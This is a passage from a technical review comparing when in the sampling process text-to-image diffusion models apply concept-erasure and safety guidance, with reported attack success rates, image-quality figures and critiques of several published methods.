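| No protection | 0.797 | 0.809 | 0.962 | 25.04 | 31.38 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 0.481 | 0.629 | 0.881 | 36.47 | 29.28 |
| + Safe Denoiser | 0.354 | 0.526 | 0.481 | 36.59 | 29.10 |
| + Safety-Guided Flow | 0.228 | 0.353 | 0.297 | 36.83 | 28.13 |
| SAFREE | 0.278 | 0.353 | 0.601 | 25.29 | 30.98 |
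| + Safe Denoiser | 0.127 | 0.207 | 0.469 | 22.55 | 30.66 |
| + Safety-Guided Flow | 0.051 | 0.164 | 0.423 | 23.73 | 30.36 |

The first three columns of figures are attack success rates. On Ring-A-Bell, adding Safety-Guided Flow to SAFREE reduced the rate from 0.278 (22 of 79 images) to 0.051 (4 of 79). On the much larger MMA-Diffusion set, the count fell from 601 to 423 out of 1,000. Many of those prompts are nearly meaningless strings that don't explicitly mention nudity, so a text defence has little to detect, but Safety-Guided Flow can still compare the image with unsafe pictures. Image quality on harmless prompts hardly changed, and Safety-Guided Flow added about a tenth of a second to the 4.2 seconds that SAFREE needs per image.

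The size of the Ring-A-Bell improvement depends on which SAFREE result is used as the baseline. Yoon and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0.114 for SAFREE on Ring-A-Bell, less than half the rate Kim and colleagues measured. Their figures for MMA-Diffusion are much closer, at 0.585 and 0.601, so the gain on that larger set is the safer estimate of what the early push adds.

### Lengthening and shifting the window

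Kim and colleagues then varied the timing in three ways, using Safety-Guided Flow on top of SAFREE throughout:

1. They kept the strength at 0.03 and extended the window from noise levels 1.0–0.8 in stages to 1.0–0.05.
2. They extended the window in the same way but reduced the strength, so that the total push stayed the same.
3. They kept the strength at 0.03 and moved a window of about the same length from 1.0–0.8 to 0.8–0.6, and so on down to 0.2–0.05.

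Attack success was lowest for windows that covered only the earliest steps, 1.0–0.8 or 1.0–0.6, and rose as the window became longer or moved later. Kim and colleagues show these results in bar charts without exact figures. They repeated the tests with Safe Denoiser and found the same pattern, except on Ring-A-Bell for the longest window at equal strength.

The test with the shifted window is the clearest evidence that early steps matter, since the length and strength of the suppression change little. The early windows did best even though the same push to the prediction moves the mixture further at later steps, where the simple sampling formula gives the predicted image more weight.

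Because the total guidance is held equal, a longer window also weakens guidance in the early steps, from a strength of 0.03 for the shortest window to about 0.006 for the longest. The longer windows may have done worse because they applied too little guidance at the start, so this test cannot show that late guidance does harm.

In the test at equal strength, every window includes the same early push and the longer ones only add to it, so differences in the results can be traced to the later steps. Under the theorem, more push never lowers the guaranteed bound, yet attack success rose with longer windows. Kim and colleagues show examples in which nudity reappears as the window lengthens. They attribute this to prolonged pushing, which they say destabilizes the denoising and can leave samples in unsafe regions. They saw something similar in a two-dimensional toy problem, where guidance over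 the full range matched the desired distribution less well than guidance that stopped halfway.

This harm may depend on the strength of the guidance. The results in the table come from a strength of only 0.0015, applied between noise levels 1.0 and 0.6. The window tests used a strength of 0.03, which is twenty times higher, and applied ten times as much guidance in total. Late guidance that destabilises sampling at 0.03 might do no damage at 0.0015, but Kim and colleagues did not test longer windows at the lower strength. They also did not try a schedule that starts strong and continues weakly to the end, although their theory would allow one. The tests therefore support strong guidance in the early steps and count against equally strong guidance later, but they leave open whether a weak late constraint would help.

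### When the other defences act

Since the nudity results all include a text defence, the early push might only supplement a constraint that continues to the end. For SAFREE, this is probably not the case. It uses the altered prompt only while the step number is at most t′, rounded to a whole number:

t′ = 10 × sigmoid(1 − cos(p, p_proj))

Here p is the original prompt representation and p_proj is the version with the unsafe directions removed. The cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the sigmoid lies between 0.5 and 0.88, and t′ rounds to a number from 5 to 9. After that many steps, SAFREE uses the original prompt again. Its other component, which dampens some coarse features of the image, stops at the same point.

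Yoon and colleagues do not state that step numbers count from the start of sampling, but that is the natural reading, since they describe t′ as setting the number of steps to filter. If so, SAFREE acts for at most about the first fifth of a fifty-step run. In the main experiment, Safety-Guided Flow continued until noise level 0.6, well after SAFREE had stopped. The model then ran for some thirty steps with the original hostile prompt and no active constraint, and the detector still flagged only 4 of the 79 Ring-A-Bell images. If Kim and colleagues let SAFREE switch off as it normally does, this result is the strongest evidence that early suppression of nudity can last.

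SAFREE's own component tests support the same conclusion. Yoon and colleagues compared the method with and without early stopping, the rule that restores the original prompt. When the method only altered the prompt, early stopping raised attack success from 0.417 to 0.461 on P4D, another set of attack prompts, and left it almost unchanged on MMA-Diffusion, at 0.597 and 0.598. When the method also damped coarse features, early stopping lowered attack success on P4D from 0.410 to 0.384 and improved FID from 42.2 to 36.4. Keeping the altered prompt for the whole run thus brought little or no extra safety.

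In the formula for combining Safe Latent Diffusion with Safe Denoiser, by contrast, Safe Latent Diffusion's guidance term remains after the early push ends, although its adaptive weight can vary between steps. The early push therefore supplements a longer defence. This combination was also the safest in the table on MMA-Diffusion. Safe Latent Diffusion alone did much worse than SAFREE (0.881 against 0.601), but with Safety-Guided Flow added to each, it did better (0.297 against 0.423). The longer coverage may explain part of that reversal, but the two combinations also differ in other ways, and the one with Safe Latent Diffusion has a much worse FID.

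Only the Safe Denoiser study tested an early push without a text defence. On MMA-Diffusion, applying the push for eleven steps reduced attack success from 0.962 to 0.633, preventing about a third of the successful attacks. SAFREE alone achieved a similar reduction, and combining the two reduced attack success to 0.469. These figures do not show whether the push failed on the remaining unsafe images or they became unsafe after it stopped.

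The benefit also depends on the kind of content. Kim and colleagues tested Safe Denoiser on CoPro, a broad collection of unsafe prompts, using 3,000 reference pictures covering several kinds of harm. They measured the average probability that a classifier assigned to an image being inappropriate. Without a text defence, Safe Denoiser reduced this from 0.319 to 0.209 for self-harm but only from 0.154 to 0.148 for hate. When they added it to SAFREE, the figure for illegal activity rose from 0.144 to 0.161. The effect of an early window on nudity therefore cannot be assumed to hold for other concepts, some of which may depend more on small details or resemble the reference pictures less.

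Safe Denoiser also reduced attack success on the newer Stable Diffusion 3, but by less. On Ring-A-Bell, the attack success rate was 0.304 without protection, 0.278 with SAFREE, and 0.203 with SAFREE and Safe Denoiser together. The attack prompts targeted older models, so this is a weaker test than the Stable Diffusion 1.4 test.

### Copying and image quality

The evidence that stopping early helps quality is stronger than the evidence that a longer push is less safe. To test copying, Kim and colleagues overtrained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on a small collection of photographs until it reproduced them, then used those photographs as the set to avoid. They measured copying by the 95th percentile of similarity between generated and training images, which only the most similar 5% exceed.

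| Noise levels with guidance | Similarity, 95th percentile | FID | CLIP score × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.437 | 41.19 | 31.78 |
| 1.0–0.8 | 0.338 | 32.44 | 30.93 |
| 1.0–0.6 | 0.328 | 35.66 | 30.93 |
| 1.0–0.4 | 0.334 | 36.97 | 31.15 |
| 1.0–0.2 | 0.324 | 40.35 | 31.32 |
| 1.0–0.05 | 0.317 | 43.07 | 31.35 |

In their summary, Kim and colleagues compare full-length guidance (similarity 0.317, FID 43.07) with early stopping (similarity 0.328, FID 32.44). In their detailed results, however, no single window achieved both early-stopping figures. The window that ended at noise level 0.8 had an FID of 32.44 and a similarity of 0.338, while the one that ended at 0.6 had an FID of 35.66 and a similarity of 0.328.

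The corrected comparison still favours a short window for most purposes. Suppression during the first fifth of the schedule produced roughly four fifths of the total reduction in copying, and FID worsened steadily as the window grew. But the longest window reduced copying most, unlike in the nudity tests, where longer windows made attacks more successful. Its images also matched the prompts slightly better than those from the short windows. A developer mainly concerned about copying, for example of private photographs, could reasonably accept the longest window's worse FID.

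The same loss of quality appeared when Kim and colleagues used the method to make Stable Diffusion 3's images more varied. Stopping guidance at noise level 0.78 gave an FID of 31.81, close to the unguided model's 29.77. Continuing it to the end raised the FID to 36.81 and made the images only slightly more varied.

### Training an edit on selected steps

Developers who edit a model's weights must also decide which sampling steps to train on. *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) presents ConceptACP, a method that avoids training over the whole sampling path. ConceptACP uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, to find the features that respond to a concept such as nudity. It records the inputs and outputs of one block of the network at selected steps, alters the outputs to counteract those features, and trains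 the block to produce the altered outputs. When SDXL-Turbo, a fast image generator, produced images in one step, ConceptACP's success rate at erasing concepts was on average 36 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method.

ConceptACP therefore suggests that effective erasure does not require training on the full path. It does not show that a constraint can stop acting early, because the edited block runs at every step of generation. With a single sampling step, the concept has no later step in which to return.

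Fast models also have fewer early steps in which to suppress a concept. Xiahou and colleagues found that several erasure methods designed for older versions of Stable Diffusion worked much less well on SDXL-Turbo, and they suspect that its small number of steps is partly responsible.

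## Waiting until the middle or late steps

Several methods intervene only after the first steps, and their developers give three reasons. Intervening early can change the whole image when only part of it is unsafe. A negative prompt can backfire if it is applied before the image contains anything to remove. A detector also has trouble finding an unsafe region while the image is still mostly noise.

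### Keeping the composition

The delay goes back to Safe Latent Diffusion, which Schramowski and colleagues published in 2023. At every step, the network predicts the noise three times: with an empty prompt, with the user's prompt p, and with a safety prompt S that lists twenty unwanted things, from "hate" to "cruelty". The sampler then uses

ε̂ = ε(x_t, ∅) + w[ε(x_t, p) − ε(x_t, ∅) − γ]

The safety term γ is the difference between the safety prediction and the empty one, with a separate weight for each element of the prediction. The weight is zero where ε(x_t, p) − ε(x_t, S) is at or above a threshold. Elsewhere it grows with the size of that difference until it reaches 1. (The printed formula has a maximum where the accompanying explanation requires a minimum.)

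Two additions govern the timing. During a warm-up of δ steps, the sampler leaves γ out of the prediction. Meanwhile it builds up a momentum term ν, which starts at zero. If k counts the steps from the start and g_k is the weighted difference just described, then:

γ_k = g_k + s_m ν_k

ν_(k+1) = βν_k + (1 − β)γ_k

The sampler also computes both lines during the warm-up, so if the safety term opposes some content throughout the warm-up, the push against that content is stronger afterwards. For example, with s_m = 0.5, β = 0.7 and a constant g of 1, the first push that reaches the image after seven warm-up steps is 1.68, and later ones approach 2.

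Schramowski and colleagues wanted to remove the inappropriate parts of a picture and change as little else as possible. They argue that strong guidance at the very start can alter a picture before its main parts exist, so they recommend waiting through a warm-up of 5 to 20 steps, and never more than half the run, before applying it. Unsafe content may already fill much of the picture when the warm-up ends, and they use momentum to counter this.

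| Setting | Warm-up steps | Guidance scale | Threshold | Momentum scale | Unsafe images, I2P (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | – | – | – | 39 | 14.43 |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 29 | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 19 | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 13 | 18.28 |
| Maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9 | 18.76 |

Shorter warm-ups go with fewer unsafe images and a worse FID, but the table doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the other settings get stronger at the same time. The weak setting usually removes superficial blood splatters but not severe injuries. It lowered the share of unsafe images from 35% to 23% on sexual prompts, but only from 43% to 36% on violent ones. On nude images, the medium setting tended to add something like a bikini, and the stronger ones something closer to a dress. For sensitive uses, such as applications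 for children, Schramowski and colleagues suggest the maximum setting, which has no warm-up, and a safety check on the finished image.

Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026) make the related criticism in *Concept Removal Guidance* that negative prompts of constant strength distort harmless details even when the unwanted concept is absent. Delaying the negative prompt is one remedy, but theirs is to steer away from the concept only when it seems to be present.

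### Reversing the guidance partway

ANT is a concept-erasure method that Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Set You Straight*, built on an experiment with ordinary guidance. They let the guidance run normally down to a switching point t′ and then reversed its direction:

ε̂ = ε(x_t, ∅) + s·sgn(t − t′)[ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t, ∅)]

Here s is the guidance scale, and sgn is 1 while t is above t′ and −1 from t′ onwards. The image first moves towards the prompt c and then away from it.

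With fifty steps, reversing at noise level 0.7 gave natural-looking pictures with one attribute changed. A doctor became a model, a man became a woman, and both old and young people became middle-aged. Reversing at 0.9, after only five steps, destroyed the structure of the image. Reversing at 0.5 was too late and changed only fine details. These are sample pictures without success rates, but they fit the coarse-to-fine order. By noise level 0.7, the sampler has a plausible layout with a person in it and can still change what kind of person appears.

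Because users of an open model can delete guidance code, Li and colleagues trained the switch into the weights. Write δ(c) for the bracket in the formula above, as the original model computes it. For the unwanted concept c, the edited model learns to predict

- ε(x_t, ∅) + ηδ(c) above t′, which still points towards the concept, and
- ε(x_t, ∅) − ηδ(c) below t′, which points away from it.

The constant η sets the strength. Two more training terms keep the prediction for an empty prompt unchanged in both stages, because that prediction affects every concept. An edited model prompted for nudity therefore still moves towards nudity at first.

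It does so only briefly. The training settings put t′ at 43 for nudity, 40 for celebrities and 47 for artistic styles. If these numbers use the same fifty-step scale as the experiment, the switch comes at noise levels 0.86, 0.80 and 0.94, and the edit leaves only the first seven, ten and three steps unchanged. The stage Li and colleagues call "mid-to-late" would then cover most of the run. The value for styles is surprising for two reasons. Style consists largely of texture, which should form late, and reversing at 0.9 had already ruined the pictures in the sampling experiment.

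On the I2P prompts, the nudity detector NudeNet found 743 exposed body parts in images from the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 23 in images from ANT. FID on harmless prompts rose only from 14.04 to 14.44. But most of that gain probably has little to do with timing. ANT trains only a small set of weights, which Li and colleagues select because they matter for the concept across many prompts and random starting points. When they trained the whole network, the count was 295. ESD, an older method that applies a similar erasing loss at all steps, left 123 in the better of its two versions. The I2P prompts come from ordinary users, and Li and colleagues leave attack prompts to future work.

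Their tests on celebrities give more evidence about timing. They erased 100 celebrities, kept another 100, and counted how often a face detector still recognised each group.

| Training | Erased celebrities recognised (%) | Kept celebrities recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 96.5 | 93.9 |
| Erasing loss at all steps | 1.9 | 77.9 |
| The same, with empty-prompt predictions held fixed | 0.4 | 78.5 |
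| Erasing loss at later steps only | 3.1 | 80.9 |
| The same, with early predictions for the concept held fixed | 9.1 | 85.5 |
| Full method, with both held fixed | 4.3 | 88.1 |

Restricting the erasing loss to later steps raised recognition of the celebrities the model was meant to keep by only three percentage points. Li and colleagues conclude that the early predictions had changed anyway, and they suspect this happened because the network uses the same weights at every step. The table covers finished portraits, so the change in early predictions is a plausible inference. When training explicitly held those predictions in place, recognition rose by another 4.6 points.

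Unlike guidance, an edit to the model affects the early steps even when the loss excludes them. The developer therefore has to train the model to behave as before at those steps.

Protecting the early steps also made erasure less complete. With empty-prompt predictions held fixed in both cases, erasing at all steps left 0.4% of the erased portraits recognisable, while the full method left 4.3%. The full method raised recognition of the kept celebrities by almost ten points. That trade-off may be worthwhile for celebrities, but a developer removing sexual images of children, for example, would be unlikely to accept it.

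### Negative prompts that create the object

Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the most direct warning against early suppression in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*. They generated images with Stable Diffusion 2 in thirty steps and examined the network's attention maps, which indicate where in the picture each word has its effect. In a picture of a woman, the attention for "glasses" settled on her head within the first four steps when the word was in the ordinary prompt, but not until the eighth when it was in the negative prompt.

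The delay occurs because the network makes the wanted and unwanted predictions separately. The unwanted prediction is based on the negative prompt, which doesn't include the word "woman", so it can't place the glasses until a face appears.

To find the critical step, Ban and colleagues divided the strength of attention to the negative word by the strength of attention to the most closely related word in the ordinary prompt. They used ten pairs of prompts and ten random starting points. For nouns, the ratio peaked at step 5, at a noise level of about 0.85. For adjectives such as "rusty", it levelled off around step 10, at a noise level near 0.7, because the object being described, such as a coin, has to form first.

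A negative prompt applied before the critical step can produce the object it is meant to exclude. In one example, the ordinary prompt gave a picture without glasses. When Ban and colleagues added "glasses" as a negative prompt for the first three steps only, the finished picture had glasses. They call this reverse activation.

In the inducing effect, subtracting an object from a plain background leaves an imprint in the object's shape. The network treats the imprint as the beginning of the object, and its ordinary prediction starts to add more of it. In the momentum effect, predictions change little from one step to the next, so the network tends to keep adding the object after the negative prompt is removed.

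Made-up numbers can illustrate this, again at a guidance scale of 4, where the result is four times the wanted prediction minus three times the unwanted one. Suppose the wanted prediction contains no glasses and the unwanted one contains 1 unit. The result is −3, a reversed imprint of glasses. Suppose the network responds to this imprint and the wanted prediction now contains 0.5. While the negative prompt stays on, the result is 4 × 0.5 − 3 = −1, which still suppresses the glasses. If the sampler switches back to an empty prompt whose prediction contains no glasses, the result jumps to 4 × 0.5 − 0 = +2, and the glasses grow.

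Ban and colleagues tested the inducing effect on five pairs of prompts with ten starting points each. They measured how much of the ordinary prediction points in the same direction as the negative one, with and without the negative prompt. The negative prompt increased this share, as they had expected. The evidence for momentum is weaker. They report a cosine similarity of up to 99.5% between consecutive predictions during the first 25 steps. But at high noise levels the network mostly predicts the noise already in the image, which barely changes between steps, so consecutive predictions would be nearly parallel whether or not an object was forming.

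Later work offers related observations but no real replication. Guo and Du repeat the finding in a short review without testing it. In *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025), a vision-language model produces negative prompts based on the image at each step, to steer the generator towards unusual designs. Replaying the same negative prompts from the start gave less creative results. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) gives an example with ordinary guidance in which an ambiguous dark patch turned into a fifth cup early on and stayed when guidance was at constant full strength. With weaker early guidance, the patch faded, leaving four cups. None of these experiments tests whether a forbidden object appears when a negative prompt is switched off after a few steps.

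Even taken at face value, reverse activation is mainly evidence against one schedule, a negative prompt that acts early and then stops. Ban and colleagues say that a negative prompt that stays on can keep cancelling the object it induced. The effect also concerns objects that would not otherwise have appeared, which excludes prompts written to produce nudity. With a harmless prompt, however, a brief early "nudity" negative prompt could in principle add nudity to the picture. Ban and colleagues give two examples of reverse activation but no rate, so how often this happens is unknown. Safety-Guided Flow may be less exposed to this because its push nearly vanishes when the image looks unlike its stored pictures.

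Ban and colleagues also varied when the negative prompt started and measured how long it had to stay on to remove an object. In one case, removal took about ten steps of negative prompting when it started at step 1, and about four when it started at step 6. When it started at step 11 or later, the object could not be removed. They present this as a reason to wait, and it does show that negative prompting in the first five steps contributed little. But both successful runs kept the negative prompt on until about step 9 or 10, so removal seems to depend on covering those steps, regardless of what happens before them.

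Their large test compared negative prompting at steps 5 to 15 with negative prompting at every step, using 6,000 prompts with five starting points each. GPT-4V, a vision-language model, judged the results, and people also judged some of them. The headings of the results table appear to be swapped, since the ratios beside them make sense only if the lower removal rates belong to the shorter window. On that reading, the shorter window removed the object in 54% of cases, compared with 63% for negative prompting at every step. The gap was wider in the human ratings, at 65% against 80%. However, GPT-4V found the shorter window's images closer to the originals in 83% of comparisons, and people did so in 88%.

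### Finding the unsafe region

A constraint that changes only part of the image has to know which part. SafeCtrl, the work of Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SafeCtrl*, adds two small modules to Stable Diffusion 2.1. One learns from ten marked examples per concept to produce a mask M, with values near 1 where the image looks unsafe. The other computes a safer version Z′ of the network's response to the prompt. The sampler blends it with the ordinary response Z:

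Z_new = (1 − M)Z + MZ′

To keep the mask from flickering, each step uses 70% of the new mask and 30% of the previous smoothed one.

Zhang and colleagues measured how well the masks matched the true regions at different noise levels, dividing the overlap of the two regions by their combined area. Accuracy was low in the first, noisy steps, then rose sharply and became stable late in the run, for example below noise level 0.2. They use this to justify suppressing mainly in the later stages. No large collection of unsafe pictures with marked regions exists, so their benchmark scores come from cars, faces and horses, with average overlap between 66% and 78%.

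The measurement shows when a detector can reliably find a region, but suppression may work better if it starts earlier. In the models discussed earlier, an object's class is settled long before noise level 0.2, so a method that waited for the best masks would have to repaint the region rather than prevent the content from forming. SafeCtrl reduced NudeNet detections on I2P from 586 to 55, but that result does not isolate the effect of the late steps.

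Zhang and colleagues also removed the mask and applied the same suppression to the whole image. Detections fell slightly further, to 48, but FID on the same prompts rose from 12.14 to 20.69. The mask therefore preserves fidelity but makes the method slightly less safe, and it is the reason suppression has to wait.

Other detectors face a milder form of the same difficulty. In *Dynamic VLM-Guided Negative Prompting for Diffusion Models* (2025), a vision-language model inspects the intermediate image, and the sampler steers the remaining steps away from any unsafe content it finds. This can work only once the image is readable. Choi and colleagues avoid an outside detector by judging whether the concept is present from the generator's own predictions, including its current estimate of the finished image. They intend this to work even when the cues in the noisy image are weak. Yu and Moon's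 SP-Guard also estimates harm early in the run. Detecting early on that something unsafe is forming seems easier than locating it exactly.

### "Later timesteps" in diffusion transformers

*Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) probably does not add support for late action, although it appears to. It presents SafeDIG, a method for newer generators such as FLUX.1 Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The researchers record how the network's internal activity differs between safe and harmful versions of the same prompt, and train a sparse autoencoder to break that difference into separate features. During generation, SafeDIG either pulls the activity towards the autoencoder's safe reconstruction or pushes it away from the harmful features. On I2P, the share of unsafe images fell from 24.7% to 11.5% for FLUX.1 Dev and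 from 45.7% to 25.7% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

In an appendix, Xue and colleagues report that intervening at "later diffusion timesteps" has a stronger safety effect, but the phrase most likely refers to longer runs with more sampling steps in total. They say that images often become safer at later timesteps even without any intervention, which would make no sense if the phrase described when the intervention acts. Their best example also combines the intervention with "50 steps", while their main experiments use 30. The observation rests on a case study of pictures of a zombie apocalypse, and they acknowledge that they did not trace the effect to particular timesteps.

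The paper's term "late trunk" refers to the last layers of the network, which the image passes through at every sampling step, though it could also be misread as meaning the late steps. On FLUX.1 Dev, steering in those layers left 24.4% of images unsafe, compared with 18.9% for the middle layers. These results compare depths in the network, so they don't show when to act.

### Local edits and whole images

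Once all the schedules are on one scale, the early and late approaches turn out to share many of their steps.

| Method | Noise levels with suppression | What it tries to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion, weak | 0.7–0 | The overall composition |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 0.86–0 | The overall composition |
| Negative prompt of Ban and colleagues | About 0.87–0.5 | Everything except one object |
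| ANT, nudity | 0.86–0 | Image structure and other concepts |
| SafeCtrl | Mainly the later stages | Everything outside the unsafe region |

The figures for Safe Latent Diffusion assume fifty steps. Safety-Guided Flow acted between 1.0 and 0.6 in its main nudity tests, so its range overlaps with every row except perhaps the last. The dispute is largely about whether to act during the first five to fifteen steps and whether to continue after 0.6.

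The results conflict on those first steps. Ban and colleagues found them nearly useless for a negative prompt, while Safety-Guided Flow was most successful when its window covered them. This could be because a negative prompt can cancel an object only after it has appeared in the picture, whereas a push away from stored pictures can work on rough layout and colour, which is all that an early prediction contains. Nobody has tested this explanation by running both methods on the same prompts with the same windows.

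The aims differ as well. Ban and colleagues score a method partly on how closely the new picture resembles the old one, and an early push that produces a different but harmless scene fails by that standard. The same outcome counts as a success in tests of early suppression on attack prompts, because those tests measure only whether the image is unsafe.

The right standard depends on the request. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a prompt for an artist rinsing off sweat in a snowy mountain hot spring, for which Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced explicit nudity. The user may well have wanted the mountain, the mist and the artist, and a late, local change can keep all of them. When someone enters near-gibberish designed to produce pornography, there is no composition worth saving, so waiting only gives the forbidden content time to form.

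## Suppressing at every step and matching strength to the step

A developer who suppresses a concept at every step does not need to know when the concept forms. However, this also interferes with steps where there is little to suppress, which can damage harmless images. Several newer methods therefore use a constraint that can act at any step but vary its strength.

### The same constraint throughout

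The best-known erasure method of this kind is ESD, which *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced. It trains a copy of the image model so that, when the prompt contains the unwanted concept c, the copy predicts

ε(x_t, ∅) − η[ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t, ∅)]

Both predictions in the formula come from the frozen original model, and η sets the strength. Training towards this target builds the plain negative prompt into the model's weights. ESD trains towards it at every noise level, whereas ANT does so only after its switching point.

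The training loop of *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* repeats four operations:

1. Draw a noise level at random.
2. Let the edited copy generate an image of the concept from pure noise down to that level.
3. Have the original model predict the noise in this half-finished image, with and without the concept in the prompt.
4. Adjust the copy so that its own prediction moves towards the target.

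Because the half-finished images come from the copy, training follows the copy's sampling path as it changes. This should reduce the error that Zheng and colleagues found when developers train on a fixed set of noisy images.

ESD has two versions. ESD-x erases a concept narrowly and interferes less with other concepts, while ESD-u erases it broadly. The project page of *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* recommends ESD-u for nudity, since a prompt can produce nudity without mentioning it.

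Spectral nullification applies a constant constraint without training. Stable Diffusion reads the prompt through cross-attention, which has many parallel units called heads. Each head first works out how strongly each position in the picture should respond to each word. It then multiplies the word's representation by a matrix W to get what the word adds to the picture. Any such matrix splits into simple parts:

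W = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

Part i responds to text in the direction u_i and writes to the image in the direction v_i, with gain σ_i. In *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026) found that a concept occupies relatively few of these directions. They identify these directions by comparing the text representations of a prompt with and without the concept, then ranking the parts by how strongly they respond to the difference. Spectral nullification then deletes the highest-ranked parts, typically the top 20%, at every step. They report that this removes concepts about as well as existing methods, and a developer can undo it at any time.

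### Measuring when a concept is active

A direction that carries nudity at the start of a run may carry mostly ordinary visual information later. Bandara, Kumari and Cheung (2026), in *Not All Steps Matter*, therefore measured the activity of each direction at each step. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 pairs of prompts such as "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a nude woman". At every step they recorded what cross-attention added to the image, averaged it over all positions, and took the difference between the two prompts. The size of this difference along v_i, averaged over six pairs, is δ_i(t). The concept energy at a step combines all directions:

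E(t) = √(Σ_i δ_i(t)²)

They did this for 36 concepts, twelve each from content (such as nudity, gore and weapons), objects (such as churches and dogs) and styles (such as Picasso and watercolour). The table gives the steps by which the model had released half and 90% of the energy. The runs on Stable Diffusion 1.4 had thirty steps.

| Category | SD 1.4, half | SD 1.4, 90% | SDXL, half | SDXL, 90% |
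|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 4.2 | 13.6 | 5.2 | 14.9 |
| Objects | 6.3 | 18.1 | 7.2 | 19.6 |
| Styles | 8.7 | 22.4 | 9.9 | 23.2 |

For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the halfway points correspond to noise levels of about 0.86, 0.79 and 0.71. The order fits the coarse-to-fine account but not the settings of ANT, which starts erasing styles earlier than nudity.

If cross-attention weakened in the same way during every run, whatever the concept, all three categories would give the same curve. Their curves differ, which is evidence against a purely general decline. Bandara and colleagues also tried to rule one out by scoring how well individual words line up with the active directions and subtracting the score of unrelated words such as "philosophy". The remainder for "nude" started high and fell towards zero. This is weaker evidence, because the remainder would fall even if the decline were entirely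 general. The text representations do not change during a run, so all the change over time in both scores comes from δ_i(t), which they share.

Energy measures when the words of the prompt affect the image. The outcome can settle at a different time, as it does in DiT-XL. Whether suppression works best at high-energy steps has to be tested separately by experiment.

### Why suppression should follow the energy

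TASN, short for Timestep-Adaptive Spectral Nullification, is the method that Bandara and colleagues built on these measurements. They divide what the top 20% of directions add to the image at step t into two parts. One comes from the directions in which the concept is active at that step and has size c_t. The other carries general visual information and has size g_t. If s_t is the strength of suppression, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), then suppression removes s_t c_t of the concept and s_t g_t of everything else. The best schedule should

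minimise Σ_t s_t² g_t², subject to Σ_t s_t c_t ≥ R

where R is the total amount of the concept to remove.

Suppose the developer suppresses slightly more at step t. The damage grows at the rate 2s_t g_t² and the removal at the rate c_t. In the best schedule the ratio of the two must be the same at every step, because otherwise the developer could move some suppression from an expensive step to a cheap one and do less damage for the same removal. Calling this common ratio λ gives

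s_t = λc_t/(2g_t²)

When g_t is about the same at every step, suppression is proportional to c_t. For example, take two steps with c equal to 3 and 1, g equal to 1 at both, and R equal to 2. Equal strengths of 0.5 achieve the removal with damage 0.5, while strengths of 0.6 and 0.2 achieve it with damage 0.4.

Bandara and colleagues checked the condition on g_t. Across the steps, g_t² had a standard deviation of 9.4% of its mean, compared with 67.1% for the energy. They then use the measured energy in place of c_t and set the strength at the peak to 1:

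s_t = [E(t)/max E]^γ

The exponent γ is normally 1, and a larger value concentrates suppression around the peak.

The advice to continue weakly rather than stop depends on Bandara and colleagues' assumption that damage grows with the square of suppression strength. If damage grew in proportion to strength, the best plan would be full suppression at the steps with the most energy until the total reached R, and none at the others. For nudity, that would be an early window. The mathematics alone therefore cannot settle the choice between a window and a full-length schedule.

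At each step, TASN also keeps only the directions that contribute at least a tenth as much as the strongest one. In the model, the discarded directions are exactly the ones that make up g_t, so discarding them should prevent all the damage without also weakening the suppression. In the tests, however, discarding directions while suppressing at full strength gave a CLIP score of 31.19 (multiplied by 100), and weakening the suppression as well raised it to 31.37, so real images don't divide as cleanly into concept and remainder as they do in the model.

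### The window experiment

The most useful result on timing comes from plain spectral nullification. Bandara and colleagues switched it on during only one part of the thirty-step run, with no other defence active, and measured attack success on P4D's nudity prompts.

| Steps with suppression | Attack success (%) | Reduction (points) | Share of energy (%) | CLIP score × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
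| None | 69.76 | – | – | 31.54 |
| 0–5 | 37.85 | 31.91 | 43 | 31.47 |
| 5–10 | 57.64 | 12.12 | 23 | 31.41 |
| 10–20 | 63.18 | 6.58 | 22 | 31.24 |
| 20–30 | 67.43 | 2.33 | 12 | 31.12 |
| All | 18.54 | 51.22 | 100 | 30.64 |

Suppression during the first five steps achieves 62% of the reduction in attack success that full-length suppression achieves, and it reduces quality the least. Suppression during the last ten steps reduces attack success by only 2.33 points and lowers the CLIP score six times as much as suppression during the first five.

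But attacks succeed twice as often when suppression acts only at steps 0–5 as when it acts at every step, so the early window does not decide the outcome in every case. The reductions in attack success from suppressing in each of the four windows separately sum to 52.9 points, close to the 51.2 points from suppressing at every step, so each window seems to make its own contribution.

The results in the table also conflict with two assumptions behind TASN. Each percentage point of energy removed lowered attack success by 0.74 points in steps 0–5 but by only 0.19 in steps 20–30, whereas the optimization assumes that a unit of energy is equally worth removing at any step. The loss in CLIP score per step tripled from the first window to the last, whereas the optimization assumes roughly constant damage per step. Both discrepancies suggest concentrating suppression even more heavily at the start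 than the energy curve implies.

The image counts are small. The rates for no suppression and for suppression at all steps correspond exactly to 143 and 38 successes out of 205. The rates for the four windows do not correspond to any whole number out of 205, so they probably come from a different number of images or an average over several runs. The 20-point gap between the early window and full-length suppression is too large to be an artefact of this, but the close match between 52.9 and 51.2 may be partly luck.

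### Less suppression and fewer successful attacks

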